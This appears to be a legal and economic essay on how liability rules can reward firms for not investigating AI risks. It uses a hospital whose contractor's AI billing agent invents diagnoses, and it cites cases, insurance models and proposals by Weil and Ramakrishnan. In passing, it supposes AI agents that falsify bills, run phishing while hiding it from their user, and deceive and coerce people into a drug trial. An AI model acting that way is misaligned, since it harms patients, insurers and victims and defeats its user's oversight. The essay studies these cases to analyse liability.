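Here *T* is the expected time or cost of the procedure, *τ* is a reference time that suits the situation, and *e* is the chance of error. An error can come from finding the wrong documents, generating a false statement from them, or making a mistake in the final check. If these failures are independent, with chances *a*, *b* and *c*, then *e* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold that depends on the stakes.

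Suppose the hospital could use an AI tool to compare a sample of bills with the doctors' notes. The check takes one hour against a reference time of ten, and the three chances of error are 2%, 3% and 5%. The combined error is about 10%, and the score is about 0.82. If the same check took ten hours, the score would drop to about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.8, the hospital would count as knowing about the invented diagnoses in the first case and not in the second. (The numbers are invented.)

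Perrier then matches these scores to the legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable enough check and got the answer. It has constructive knowledge if a good enough check was available but the company didn't run it. To be willfully blind, a company must be aware that the fact is highly probable, have a check available that needs almost no resources or is almost certain to be right, and deliberately decide not to run it or arrange its systems so that it never runs. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A search of the firm's records would take seconds, but a manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit.

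The proposal helps with the second half of the *Global-Tech* test. The cheaper and more reliable a check is, the harder it is to cite cost or difficulty as the explanation for refusing to run it, and courts could ask for evidence of both. As AI makes checking cheaper, some ignorance that looked reasonable a few years ago will look deliberate.

The score is much less help with the first half, because it measures how easily a company could have found out and contains no term for what anyone suspected. A hospital with superb software and no suspicions would get a high score, but it would not be willfully blind. Somebody also has to choose the reference time and the threshold, and these choices could decide a case. Perrier demonstrates the score in a toy simulation with 62 invented documents. The score covers procedures available to the company, so a buyer with no access to its contractor's records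 would score low. Perrier suggests treating a persistently low capacity to find out important facts as evidence of negligence. That would make a deliberately uninformative contract less attractive, but negligence does not satisfy a rule that requires knowledge.

### When knowledge stops mattering

The cases so far decide when avoiding knowledge counts as having it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court instead made knowledge itself matter less in a copyright case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

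Cox sells internet access. A monitoring company sent it more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to suspected infringement, such as illegal music sharing, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox warned and suspended some subscribers, but music companies argued that it did too little and kept serving people it knew were infringing. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

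For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held a company liable for *contributory infringement* if it knew of someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court majority seems to have rejected that test, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). A company is not liable "for merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some people will use it to infringe (opinion quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The provider must have intended the infringement, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the provider induced it or offered a service tailored to it.

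All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two objected to the reasoning. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the music companies had not shown the necessary intent. But she would have kept other routes to liability open, including *aiding and abetting* (knowingly helping someone else do wrong). Holland & Knight (2026) caution that knowingly serving repeat infringers might still help prove intent in some cases.

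The Cox decision removes an incentive to stay ignorant. Under the old test, a provider that read a notice and did nothing risked liability it might have avoided by not reading it. Now it can read every notice without becoming liable for that reason alone. But the old risk also gave providers a reason to act on notices, and the decision removes much of that reason too. Cox had argued that liability would force providers to cut off whole households and businesses over one user's actions, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). If Cox was right, the old rule may have led providers to cut off too many customers, as well as discouraging them from reading notices.

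Which effect matters more probably depends on the provider. A provider that wants to stop infringement can now investigate with less fear of what it will find, while one that profits from infringers no longer needs to avoid knowing about them, because it can know and keep serving them. Other pressures to act remain, including a copyright safe harbor that requires a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider's knowledge does little for copyright owners if the provider doesn't have to act on it.

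The ruling concerns only one kind of copyright liability, though it may influence others. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, notes that the Court has long treated copyright and patent law in parallel. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects copyright owners to find it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. Criminal law already has a similar approach to people who supply a service that others misuse. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, concludes that a supplier's knowledge and indifference generally don't make it guilty of a customer's crime. It contrasts FedEx, which allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, with Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution ads to help advertisers avoid detection. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the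 trial, while several Backpage executives pleaded guilty or were convicted.

In the hospital chain, reasoning like this would mainly help the model developer. It sells a general service, and may learn that a few customers use it for fraudulent billing without itself intending any fraud. The hospital group submits the claims to Medicare itself, so *Cox* gives it no defense.

### Three versions of the hospital

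In the first version, the hospital group never asked its contractor about AI and received no warnings. This is not willful blindness, because nobody believed that false claims were highly probable. It is also not clearly reckless under the False Claims Act, unless a court accepts that a risk can be too obvious to miss. The same is true of the director who cancelled a review without suspecting anything.

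It must be highly probable that the claims are false, or under the False Claims Act there must at least be a substantial risk that they are. Proving that the director thought the contractor probably used AI would not be enough. Someone may be almost certain that an AI agent is somewhere in the chain and have no idea that it invents diagnoses. Misaligned behavior is especially hard to suspect in advance, because the first signs of it often come from the checks that the hospital didn't make.

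In the second version, the two clerks showed the director diagnoses that appeared nowhere in the notes, and the director did not ask the contractor about them. The director now faces a serious risk under the False Claims Act. If the director understood that many other bills might be false and kept submitting them, that is close to the Supreme Court's description of recklessness, which doesn't require proof of an act of avoidance. Willful blindness is harder to establish. Two examples might suggest a clerical mistake, and a director who honestly thought so would lack the belief that willful blindness requires. Under *Musselman*, however, repeated and specific warnings to a person responsible for billing could make the failure to ask count as avoidance. The case would be considerably stronger if the director told the clerks to put nothing more in writing.

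In the third version, the hospital told the contractor not to say what software it used or report problems with that software. The hospital went beyond a lack of curiosity by blocking a source of information, as Sham did with the patent lawyer. A jury may infer from the instruction that the hospital expected bad news. If the director gave the instruction after hearing from the clerks, this is the clearest case of willful blindness of the three.

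The case against the hospital would be weaker if the same words had been in the contract from the start. The hospital could say that it wanted to protect the contractor's trade secrets or avoid receiving too many technical reports, and it might have had no reason at that time to think that any claim would be false. A court would then have strong evidence that the hospital avoided learning the facts, but little evidence that it believed any claim would be false.

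## How can liability make it cheaper not to test or ask?

A court is unlikely to find a hospital group willfully blind if the group has received no warnings about its bills. If its managers care only about money, whether they ask the contractor to test its AI agent depends on what the answer would be worth to them. Economists call this the *value of information*, which is the expected cost of deciding without the answer minus the expected cost of deciding with it. A free answer normally can't make anyone worse off, because they can ignore it. Liability can change that, because a court may treat a hospital that has the answer more harshly than one that never asked.

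### What one answer is worth

Say there is a 20% chance that the agent is unsafe, meaning that it is prone to adding diagnoses the doctor's notes do not support. An unsafe agent has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm to patients and insurers, and a safe agent causes none. Asking costs $20,000 and always produces a correct answer. A fix costs $300,000 and removes 80% of the risk. The hospital pays for both the asking and the fix. (All of these figures are hypothetical.)

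If the hospital doesn't ask, the expected harm is 20% × 10% × $10 million, or $200,000. Installing the fix anyway would cost $300,000 and prevent only $160,000 of expected harm.

If the hospital asks, it spends $20,000 whatever the answer. It then has a 20% chance of spending $300,000 on the fix, which adds $60,000 on average. The fix cuts an unsafe agent's chance of causing harm from 10% to 2%, so the remaining expected harm is 20% × 2% × $10 million, or $40,000. The expected total is $20,000 + $60,000 + $40,000 = $120,000.

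Counting everyone's costs, asking therefore saves $80,000. The general formula is

saving = *q* × (*s* × *r* × *H* − *F*) − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the agent is unsafe, *r* is the chance that an unsafe agent causes harm, and *H* is the size of the harm. The fix costs *F* and removes a share *s* of the risk, and asking costs *c*. In the example, 20% × ($800,000 − $300,000) − $20,000 = $80,000.

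The hospital, however, counts only the costs it bears, and those depend on the law. Suppose it has to pay for harm only if it knew the agent was unsafe. Not asking then costs it nothing. Asking costs $80,000 if the fix ends its liability ($20,000 to ask plus an average of $60,000 for the fix), and $120,000 if it still has to pay for the remaining harm. The hospital therefore saves at least $80,000 by not asking, while patients and insurers bear $200,000 of expected harm.

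If victims always proved the harm and the hospital always paid for it, not asking would cost the hospital $200,000 and asking would cost $120,000, so it would ask.

### Is finding out part of reasonable care?

Strict liability works like the second rule if courts make no mistakes. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes faces the same costs as society as a whole, so it looks for information whenever the information is worth having. Shavell assumed that firms care only about average costs and have no insurance.

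Under negligence, the result depends on what reasonable care includes. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extends Shavell's analysis and compares several versions of the rule. Under the most demanding version, a firm that fails to inform itself is negligent whatever else it does, so a hospital that doesn't ask would pay for all $200,000 of expected harm. A hospital that asks and fixes an unsafe agent has taken reasonable care, so it spends only $80,000 and the victims bear the remaining $40,000 of expected harm. Asking therefore saves the hospital $120,000 but saves society only $80,000. Kaplow and Shavell had argued for this reason that negligence can give firms too much incentive to seek information.

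At the other extreme, a court could require only the care that made sense given what the firm actually knew. A hospital that hasn't asked has no reason to spend $300,000 to prevent $160,000 of expected harm. It does nothing, meets the standard and pays $0, while asking would again cost it $80,000. A rule that looks like ordinary negligence can therefore reward ignorance as much as one that holds firms liable only if they knew.

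Real courts are somewhere in between, since they can hold a firm responsible for what reasonable care would have revealed. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil predicts that courts in AI cases will focus fairly narrowly on whether AI companies used well-established safety practices. If courts treat buyers the same way, and few hospitals question their contractors about AI, a court may not consider a hospital careless for failing to ask.

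Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that courts can't include a precaution in the standard of care if they can't observe it. Firms will therefore tend to neglect such precautions under negligence, but not under strict liability. For example, a court can easily check whether the hospital sent its contractor a questionnaire, but it is much harder to check whether anyone thought about the replies.

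### What insurance changes

Most firms carry liability insurance, which Shavell's 1992 analysis left out. Suppose that harm always leads to payment, that the hospital buys full coverage at a price equal to its expected losses, and that the insurer can tell whether the hospital has asked and what it learned. A hospital that hasn't asked pays a premium of $200,000 and faces no further cost. A hospital that asks pays $20,000 to do so, and nothing more if the agent is safe. If the agent is unsafe, it also pays $300,000 for the fix and $200,000 to insure the remaining risk, for a total of $520,000. The average cost of asking is still $120,000, but the hospital has replaced a certain cost with an uncertain one.

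Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble *classification risk*. They prove that, under strict liability with ordinary insurance, information has negative value to the firm exactly when the cost of this risk is greater than the savings from better-informed care. In the example, the hospital will prefer not to ask if it would pay more than $80,000 to avoid the gamble. They also find that, without insurance, free information always has positive value under strict liability, even to a firm that dislikes risk. Insurance changes the result because a policy bought without asking also protects the hospital against having a bad agent, and a hospital that asks first loses that part of the protection.

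A large hospital group probably wouldn't give up $80,000 to avoid a gamble of this size. A small clinic might, and so might a manager who would have to find an unbudgeted $300,000 for the fix. The result also depends on whether insurers can tell which firms have the information. In an earlier model of negligence, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information kept a positive value when insurers could not.

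An insurer could remove the gamble with a policy that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, in which every firm pays the same premium and a firm that discovers a dangerous activity gets a rebate for the extra care it takes. In the example, the premium would be $100,000 and the rebate $300,000, the price of the fix. A hospital that asks would then pay $120,000 whatever it learned, compared with $200,000 if it bought ordinary coverage and didn't ask. The insurer would break even on average, but it would have to verify both the problem and the fix, and refuse to pay for harm from an unsafe agent that the hospital had not fixed.

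Insurers may not want to look very closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence cited comes from cyber insurance, but according to the paper, there is no reason why AI would be different.

Insurance can also weaken the pressure from liability more directly. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that victims of medical malpractice typically recover no more than the insurance policy's limit, and that doctors rarely pay out of their own pockets. Insurers can raise premiums after a bad year, which restores some of the pressure. Many buyers of AI services may already have coverage, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover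 most or all of the AI harms seen so far, apart from catastrophes. If so, a hospital may be able to insure itself without finding out what AI its contractor uses.

### When victims cannot prove the harm

So far the example has assumed that victims always win if the law is on their side. In practice they need evidence, and asking creates evidence: test results, emails about those results, and a decision about the fix. Suppose victims succeed 30% of the time without such records and 90% of the time with them. Suppose the records also double the damages, because they show the hospital knew about the risk and a jury punishes it for that.

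If the hospital doesn't ask, it expects to pay 30% of the $200,000 expected harm, or $60,000. If it asks, it spends $20,000 on asking and an average of $60,000 on the fix. The remaining expected harm is $40,000, for which it expects to pay 90% × $40,000 × 2 = $72,000. Asking costs the hospital $152,000 in total, so it saves $92,000 by not asking, even though asking would save society $80,000.

Doubling the damages is a harsh assumption for a hospital that asked a question and promptly paid for a fix, because punitive damages are for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. But even without the doubling, asking would cost $116,000, nearly twice as much as not asking.

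It is useful to work out how often victims would have to win without records before asking became the cheaper choice.

| What the records do | Cost of asking | Asking is cheaper if victims win without records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so victims win equally often either way | $80,000 plus the win rate × $40,000 | More than 50% of the time |
| Raise the win rate to 90% | $116,000 | More than 58% of the time |
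| Raise the win rate to 90% and double damages | $152,000 | More than 76% of the time |
| Give the hospital a complete defense | $80,000 | More than 40% of the time |

The first row shows that even if records could never hurt the hospital, it would save money by not asking as long as victims won less than half the time. If it asked, it would pay the full price of a fix to prevent harm that it mostly wouldn't have had to pay for. Keeping the records out of court therefore wouldn't be enough to make asking worthwhile in the example, where victims win only 30% of the time. A complete defense for hospitals that ask wouldn't be enough either, because asking would still cost $80,000 and not asking $60,000.

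### Untested chemicals

The chemical industry has faced a similar choice for decades. Someone who develops cancer years after exposure to a chemical generally has to prove that the chemical probably caused it. This takes scientific research, which the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that this rule generally lets manufacturers avoid liability by doing no research, because nobody else is likely to do it for the victims. Testing may give plaintiffs the evidence they need, and courts don't reliably protect companies that have tested well.

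Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Showing that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals would take about six million rodents, so nobody will ever run that experiment. But one or two laboratory tests can provide basic screening. In Wagner's view, courts wrongly made victims responsible for both kinds of uncertainty, although manufacturers could have prevented the second.

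The available data fit this argument. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that no toxicity information existed for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals on the market. The figure was 38% for pesticide ingredients and 25% for drug ingredients, both of which generally have to undergo testing before sale. Among the unregulated chemicals, toxicity information was no more common for those produced in quantities of at least a million pounds a year than for those produced in smaller quantities. If fear of lawsuits made companies test, one would expect more research on the chemicals that reached the most people.

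The data don't show how much of the ignorance was strategic. According to Wagner, testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost between $300,000 and $700,000 in 1982, and competitors could use the results for free. Customers tended to assume that products were safe, and the managers responsible could expect to leave their jobs before anyone fell ill. Companies would have had most of these reasons not to test even if nobody could sue them. The data are good evidence that liability failed to make companies test, but much weaker evidence that it deterred companies that would otherwise have tested. Wagner only partly blames the courts' rules for the lack of testing.

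This research also weakens the case for strict liability. Wagner criticizes Shavell for assuming that victims have other ways to get the information they need to win. If they don't, a firm won't pay for all the harm it causes, and it loses the incentive to investigate that Shavell expected strict liability to create.

Chemicals are not a perfect comparison for AI. Wagner notes that ignorance protects manufacturers less when a harm appears immediately, or when a rare disease points to a single substance. An invented diagnosis is easier to detect than a cancer with many possible causes, because anyone who compares the claim with the doctor's notes can see that they don't match. But someone has to make that comparison, and then show that the agent, rather than a clerk, was to blame.

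### AI developers and what they investigate

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) makes a similar argument about the companies that build the most capable AI models. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main basis for lawsuits against these companies, but warns that any form of liability can discourage them from investigating their own models.

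Lawsuits, like bad publicity, give companies a reason not to look for faults in their products. A developer that investigates a risk can later cite the investigation as proof of reasonable care. But the record of that investigation also creates what Ramakrishnan calls "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys." It may help to prove that the model caused the harm, and it may show that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer that has found a warning sign also has a reason to stop investigating, because going further could turn a suspicion into proof.

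Ramakrishnan thinks this matters more for AI than for most products because so much of the expertise and technology is inside the companies. If developers don't study how a model might escape human control, few others can. Ramakrishnan also argues that regulators can demand tests and disclosures from makers of cars and chemicals, while AI developers face no comparable regime. Recent laws in California and New York, which Ramakrishnan also cites, have narrowed that difference by requiring developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic behavior.

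How developers release their models can also affect the evidence. Some let customers use a model only through an API, a connection to the developer's computers, which can log what each customer does. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run it on their own machines. If a criminal uses an open model in a cyberattack, the victims will often find it harder to prove which model it was. Ramakrishnan argues that open release may be riskier yet expose the developer to fewer successful lawsuits.

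In terms of the hospital example, publishing the weights lowers the win rate. But it also lets outside researchers examine the model without the developer's permission, a benefit the example leaves out. Developers have many other reasons for choosing an open or closed release, so we can infer little from the choice alone about whether they are trying to avoid evidence.

Ramakrishnan's argument is mostly about incentives. He warns against treating developers as purely self-interested, but also against assuming that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it is still hard to know how strongly real developers respond to these incentives.

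### Would strict liability solve the problem?

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the strongest case for strict liability. It argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, and that negligence law gives developers little reason to find out because it only requires them to use established safety practices. Under strict liability, a developer pays even for harm that those practices could not have prevented, so it gains from finding better ones. Courts would also avoid difficult arguments about what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

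This matters most for misaligned behavior. Weil's 2025 article describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal identities, and hides this well enough that a careful user wouldn't notice. Under current law, the victims may have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the harm, and there may not be one. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable for conduct that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, but only if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

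A rule like this could still reward some ignorance further down a deployment chain. If a software vendor tests its agent and finds that it tends to invent diagnoses, the vendor can no longer say that the behavior was unforeseeable. The words "could have reasonably foreseen" limit the problem, because a vendor can't escape responsibility by failing to notice something obvious.

Neither of Weil's articles directly addresses the incentive not to test, but they suggest that a developer gains little by not knowing about harm if it has to pay regardless of what it knew. The hospital is in the same position when victims always prove the harm, and in that case it does ask.

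Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be at best a partial solution. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it can still increase damages for pain and suffering or lead to punitive damages. A legislature could abolish both, but compensation alone may be too little to make companies careful. Victims would also still have to prove what caused the harm, so evidence of causation becomes even more damaging to a developer that can't defend itself by showing that it took care. For example, under negligence, a developer that publishes dangerous weights without a good reason could be found careless for the release itself. Strict liability removes that risk, and with it a reason to choose a logged release over an open one.

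Strict liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed a developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets, choosing between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable release with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release or to pay for a study of how large the damage might be.

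To address harms too large to pay for, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that a catastrophe could have happened. In his example, a misaligned AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If running the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million on top of compensation. Weil would allow such awards without proof of malice or recklessness.

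Damages of this kind would depend on the risk rather than on what the developer knew, so evidence that it knew would no longer increase them, which would remove one of the penalties for finding out. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the developer's own tests might be the best evidence it had, so a developer with no tests could dispute the estimate more easily.

A developer that can make its customers cover its losses also has less reason to investigate. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of frontier models and would void contracts that force others to indemnify them. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, reasoning that a cautious insurer would demand evidence of safety before selling a policy. That could work well if insurers did demand evidence, but experience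 with cyber insurance makes this uncertain.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong for a human, or clearly violated people's expectations of safety, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. The developer could respond with evidence of the care it took. In the hospital example, a change like this would help victims win more often when there are no records, while keeping records useful as a defense. If that defense always succeeded, asking would be worthwhile even if victims won only a little over 40% of cases without records. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone would be enough, even with new penalties for failing to investigate, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before harm occurs.

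### When a record of care is worth having

Developers that have already been sued do use their testing records. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, each AI developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

One of these cases shows how records of safety work can both hurt and help a company in court. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over a chatbot that had allegedly encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and released the chatbot over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The allegations about objections would be harder to make against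 a company with no safety staff, but such a company would also have no tests to cite in its defense.

Negligence liability therefore gives a company's lawyers an argument for testing. As Ramakrishnan points out, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that following or exceeding best practice will offer some protection in court. Strict liability removes that argument because good practice is no defense, although the lawyers can still say that testing prevents accidents.

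The defense is worth more to a company that expects to be sued. OpenAI sells a chatbot to the public under its own name, so a family that suspects the chatbot can find out which company made it. A billing contractor whose agent adds false diagnoses may expect never to need a defense, because most patients don't know the agent exists.

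## Why can a company be safer not asking what AI its contractors use?

The default rule in American law favors the hospital group. An *independent contractor* does a job for someone else without that person controlling how the work is done. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Independent Contractor*, whoever hires such a contractor is not liable to others for what the contractor does or fails to do. If the billing contractor is careless with its AI agent, an injured patient would normally have to sue the contractor.

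In *A Court's Silence Broken*, a lawyer's note on Illinois law, Esposito explains that a hirer generally escapes liability because it does not control the means and methods of the contractor's work. This rule makes sense when the contractor knows the job best and can best prevent accidents, but it also means that a hirer is safest from liability when it stays out of the contractor's work.

### The exceptions

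The main exceptions appear in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American common law that many courts follow. A hirer is liable for physical harm if it does not take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor (section 411), or if it keeps control of any part of the work and uses that control carelessly (section 414). The California Supreme Court's *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002) sets out both rules. Other sections cover duties that a hirer cannot delegate. For example, under section 424, a hirer legally required to provide a specific safeguard is liable if its contractor fails to provide it, and section 416 covers work that carries a "peculiar risk of physical harm" (quoted in *Thompson v. Jess*).

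The exception for careless selection gives a hirer a reason to ask questions. In May 2026 the Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his vehicle in Illinois (Husch Blackwell, *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers*, 2026). The freight broker C.H. Robinson had hired the trucking company. Montgomery argued that the broker should have been wary because federal regulators had given the company only a "conditional" safety rating and cited problems with its drivers, crashes and maintenance (Illinois Lawyer Now, *Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of Negligent Hiring Freight Broker Suits*, 2026). The Court decided only that federal law does not block lawsuits like this one, so Montgomery still has to prove that the broker was careless.

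Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) tells brokers to document their vetting and "ask hard questions." Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) notes that two justices pointed to reasonable vetting as a way for brokers to limit their liability. A broker can look up a trucking company's safety rating in minutes, but nobody publishes a comparable rating for billing contractors' AI agents. A hospital that vets its contractor only at signing will also learn nothing about a model the vendor installs a year later.

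### How oversight can become control

Suppose the hospital keeps checking after it signs, by reading the agent's output each month, telling the contractor which settings to use and approving each new version. If the agent then causes harm, a lawyer for the victims can argue that the hospital had kept control of part of the work and used it badly, an argument the hospital would not face if it had never looked.

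A company can avoid liability by staying out of its contractor's work, as *Carney v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2016) shows. The railroad had hired a company to remove old bridges in Chicago, and a falling girder severed a worker's legs. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the railroad without a trial. Holland (2017) explains that such a hirer is liable only for its own negligence in using control that it kept, and the court saw no real dispute that the railroad had left the work to the contractor. According to the IADC's *Liability for Injuries to Subcontractors*, a North Carolina general contractor whose only direction to the framing crew was to provide framers and "go and work" avoided liability on similar grounds.

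*Redinger v. Living, Inc.* (1985) had the opposite outcome. A general contractor's superintendent ordered one subcontractor to move piles of dirt while another subcontractor's employee was working nearby, and the machine moving the dirt crushed the employee's finger. The Texas Supreme Court adopted section 414 and held the general contractor liable because it had kept the power to decide the order of the work and had used that power carelessly.

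How much a hirer must do before it loses its protection varies by state. Under the Illinois Courts' model jury instruction *Construction Negligence*, jurors decide whether the hirer kept "some control over the safety of the work." In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021), Cuéllar wrote for California's supreme court that a hirer loses its protection only if it actually exercises its control in a way that contributes to the injury, or if it withholds critical information about a hidden hazard. The decision reversed a lower court, which had upheld a finding that Qualcomm was liable for failing to warn an electrical contractor's worker about a live circuit. Severson & Werson, a law firm, summarized the lower court's ruling as making careless omissions enough for liability. A California hospital could therefore put a right to inspect the agent in its contract at little risk, but it would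 take on more risk if it used that right to direct the work.

The legal risk of asking is narrower than a cautious lawyer might suggest. The official comments to section 414 say that a general right to inspect progress, receive reports or make suggestions is not enough control. *"Controlling employer" under OSHA is not sufficient control under section 414* (Reed, 2025) reports that in Illinois, even being responsible for a site under federal workplace safety rules does not by itself establish control. So a hospital that asks what software its contractor uses, and reads the answer, has probably not taken control of the contractor's work.

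But if the answer is alarming, the hospital will want to tell the contractor what to change, which counts as direction. The same comments say that a hirer with control can be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the work was dangerous and had the chance to stop it. A hospital that finds a problem and gives orders is therefore more exposed to liability than one that found nothing. The hospital could end the contract instead, but that is expensive if a change of settings might fix the fault.

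Courts developed these rules for building sites, and applying them to a hospital supervising a contractor's AI is an inference. The sections also concern physical harm, whereas a false bill mostly costs money. They would matter more if an invented diagnosis entered a patient's medical record and led another doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug.

Control matters in other areas of law too, however, including the federal privacy rules for hospitals. In copyright, one form of liability requires the "right and ability to supervise" the infringer, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that a user may escape it when an AI system acts too independently to supervise. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, is less worried about gaps in liability. Petrin thinks most harm can be traced to some company's failure in designing, choosing or supervising a system,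 and that AI mainly creates gaps where everyone took reasonable care or where a rule requires knowledge or intent that nobody had. Petrin is probably right that somebody in the chain has usually failed, but that is little help to a patient if the contractor at fault cannot pay.

### What contracts add

The hospital group may have to pay some losses itself whatever the general rule says, since it submits the claims to Medicare. It will then want its money back from the contractor. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a *liability cap* is a limit on what a party must pay. Suppose the contractor charges $400,000 a year, promises to indemnify the hospital and caps its liability at one year's fees. If false claims cost the hospital $10 million, it will recover at most $400,000. (These figures are invented.)

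Liability caps seem common in AI vendor contracts. Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, cite a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, often at a monthly subscription fee, and only 17% promised that their product complied with regulations. They don't name the study, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They also describe contracts that limit the customer's right to audit the system and require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that such terms distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products do. Tschider adds that a person assigned to supervise an AI system can end up taking the blame for one they don't understand.

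A contract may prevent a buyer from examining a supplier's AI agent, and what the buyer learns can weaken its claim against the supplier. A badly protected buyer still has a reason to investigate, because it will bear the loss, and a hospital that already knows it will be sued for everything might well do so. In *Galli v. Metz* (1992), a dispute over the sale of a business, a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a buyer who completes a deal after the seller has disclosed that a promise in it is untrue generally can't sue over that promise later, unless the buyer expressly keeps the right to. Under that approach, a hospital that asks about the agent before signing, hears that it sometimes adds diagnoses and signs anyway may have given up its best grounds for suing. A hospital that didn't ask could still sue on the contractor's promise of accurate claims. A good lawyer can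 solve this by adding a sentence that reserves the hospital's rights, but only if someone thinks of it before the hospital signs.

The wording of a contractor's promise can also reward ignorance. A *warranty* is a promise that a fact is true. If a contractor warrants that its software does not add unsupported diagnoses, it has broken the warranty if the software adds one, whatever the contractor believed. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" means the contractor has broken the promise only if it knew the claim was false. Contracts often define whose knowledge counts, and may name two or three senior people.

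A contractor that has never tested the agent can honestly give the second kind of warranty. The vendor can give the contractor the same warranty, and the developer can give it to the vendor. The hospital would then have truthful assurances but no information about how the agent behaves. Testing would make each supplier's warranty harder to give. Lawyers often deal with this by defining knowledge as what a person knows "after reasonable inquiry," which gives each supplier a small duty to inquire.

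Vendors also have a legal reason to avoid discovering faults in their AI agents. New York courts, for instance, will not enforce a liability cap to protect a party guilty of gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. A vendor that discovers its agent is inflating bills and keeps selling it could therefore lose a cap that would have covered an ordinary mistake. Fixing the fault would preserve the cap, but a vendor that expects the fix to be too expensive may prefer not to know about the fault.

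### What insurers ask and exclude

Some insurers are now trying to stop ordinary policies from covering harm done by AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional services, that applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Loring and Sevener also say that claims over biased algorithms do not fit neatly into existing cyber, professional or general liability policies.

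An insurance exclusion that applies whether or not the policyholder knew about the AI gives a hospital a strong reason to ask whether its billing contractor uses AI. A hospital that doesn't ask may pay for a policy that does not cover its billing. After a loss, however, the exclusion could discourage the hospital from asking, since the answer could let the insurer refuse to pay.

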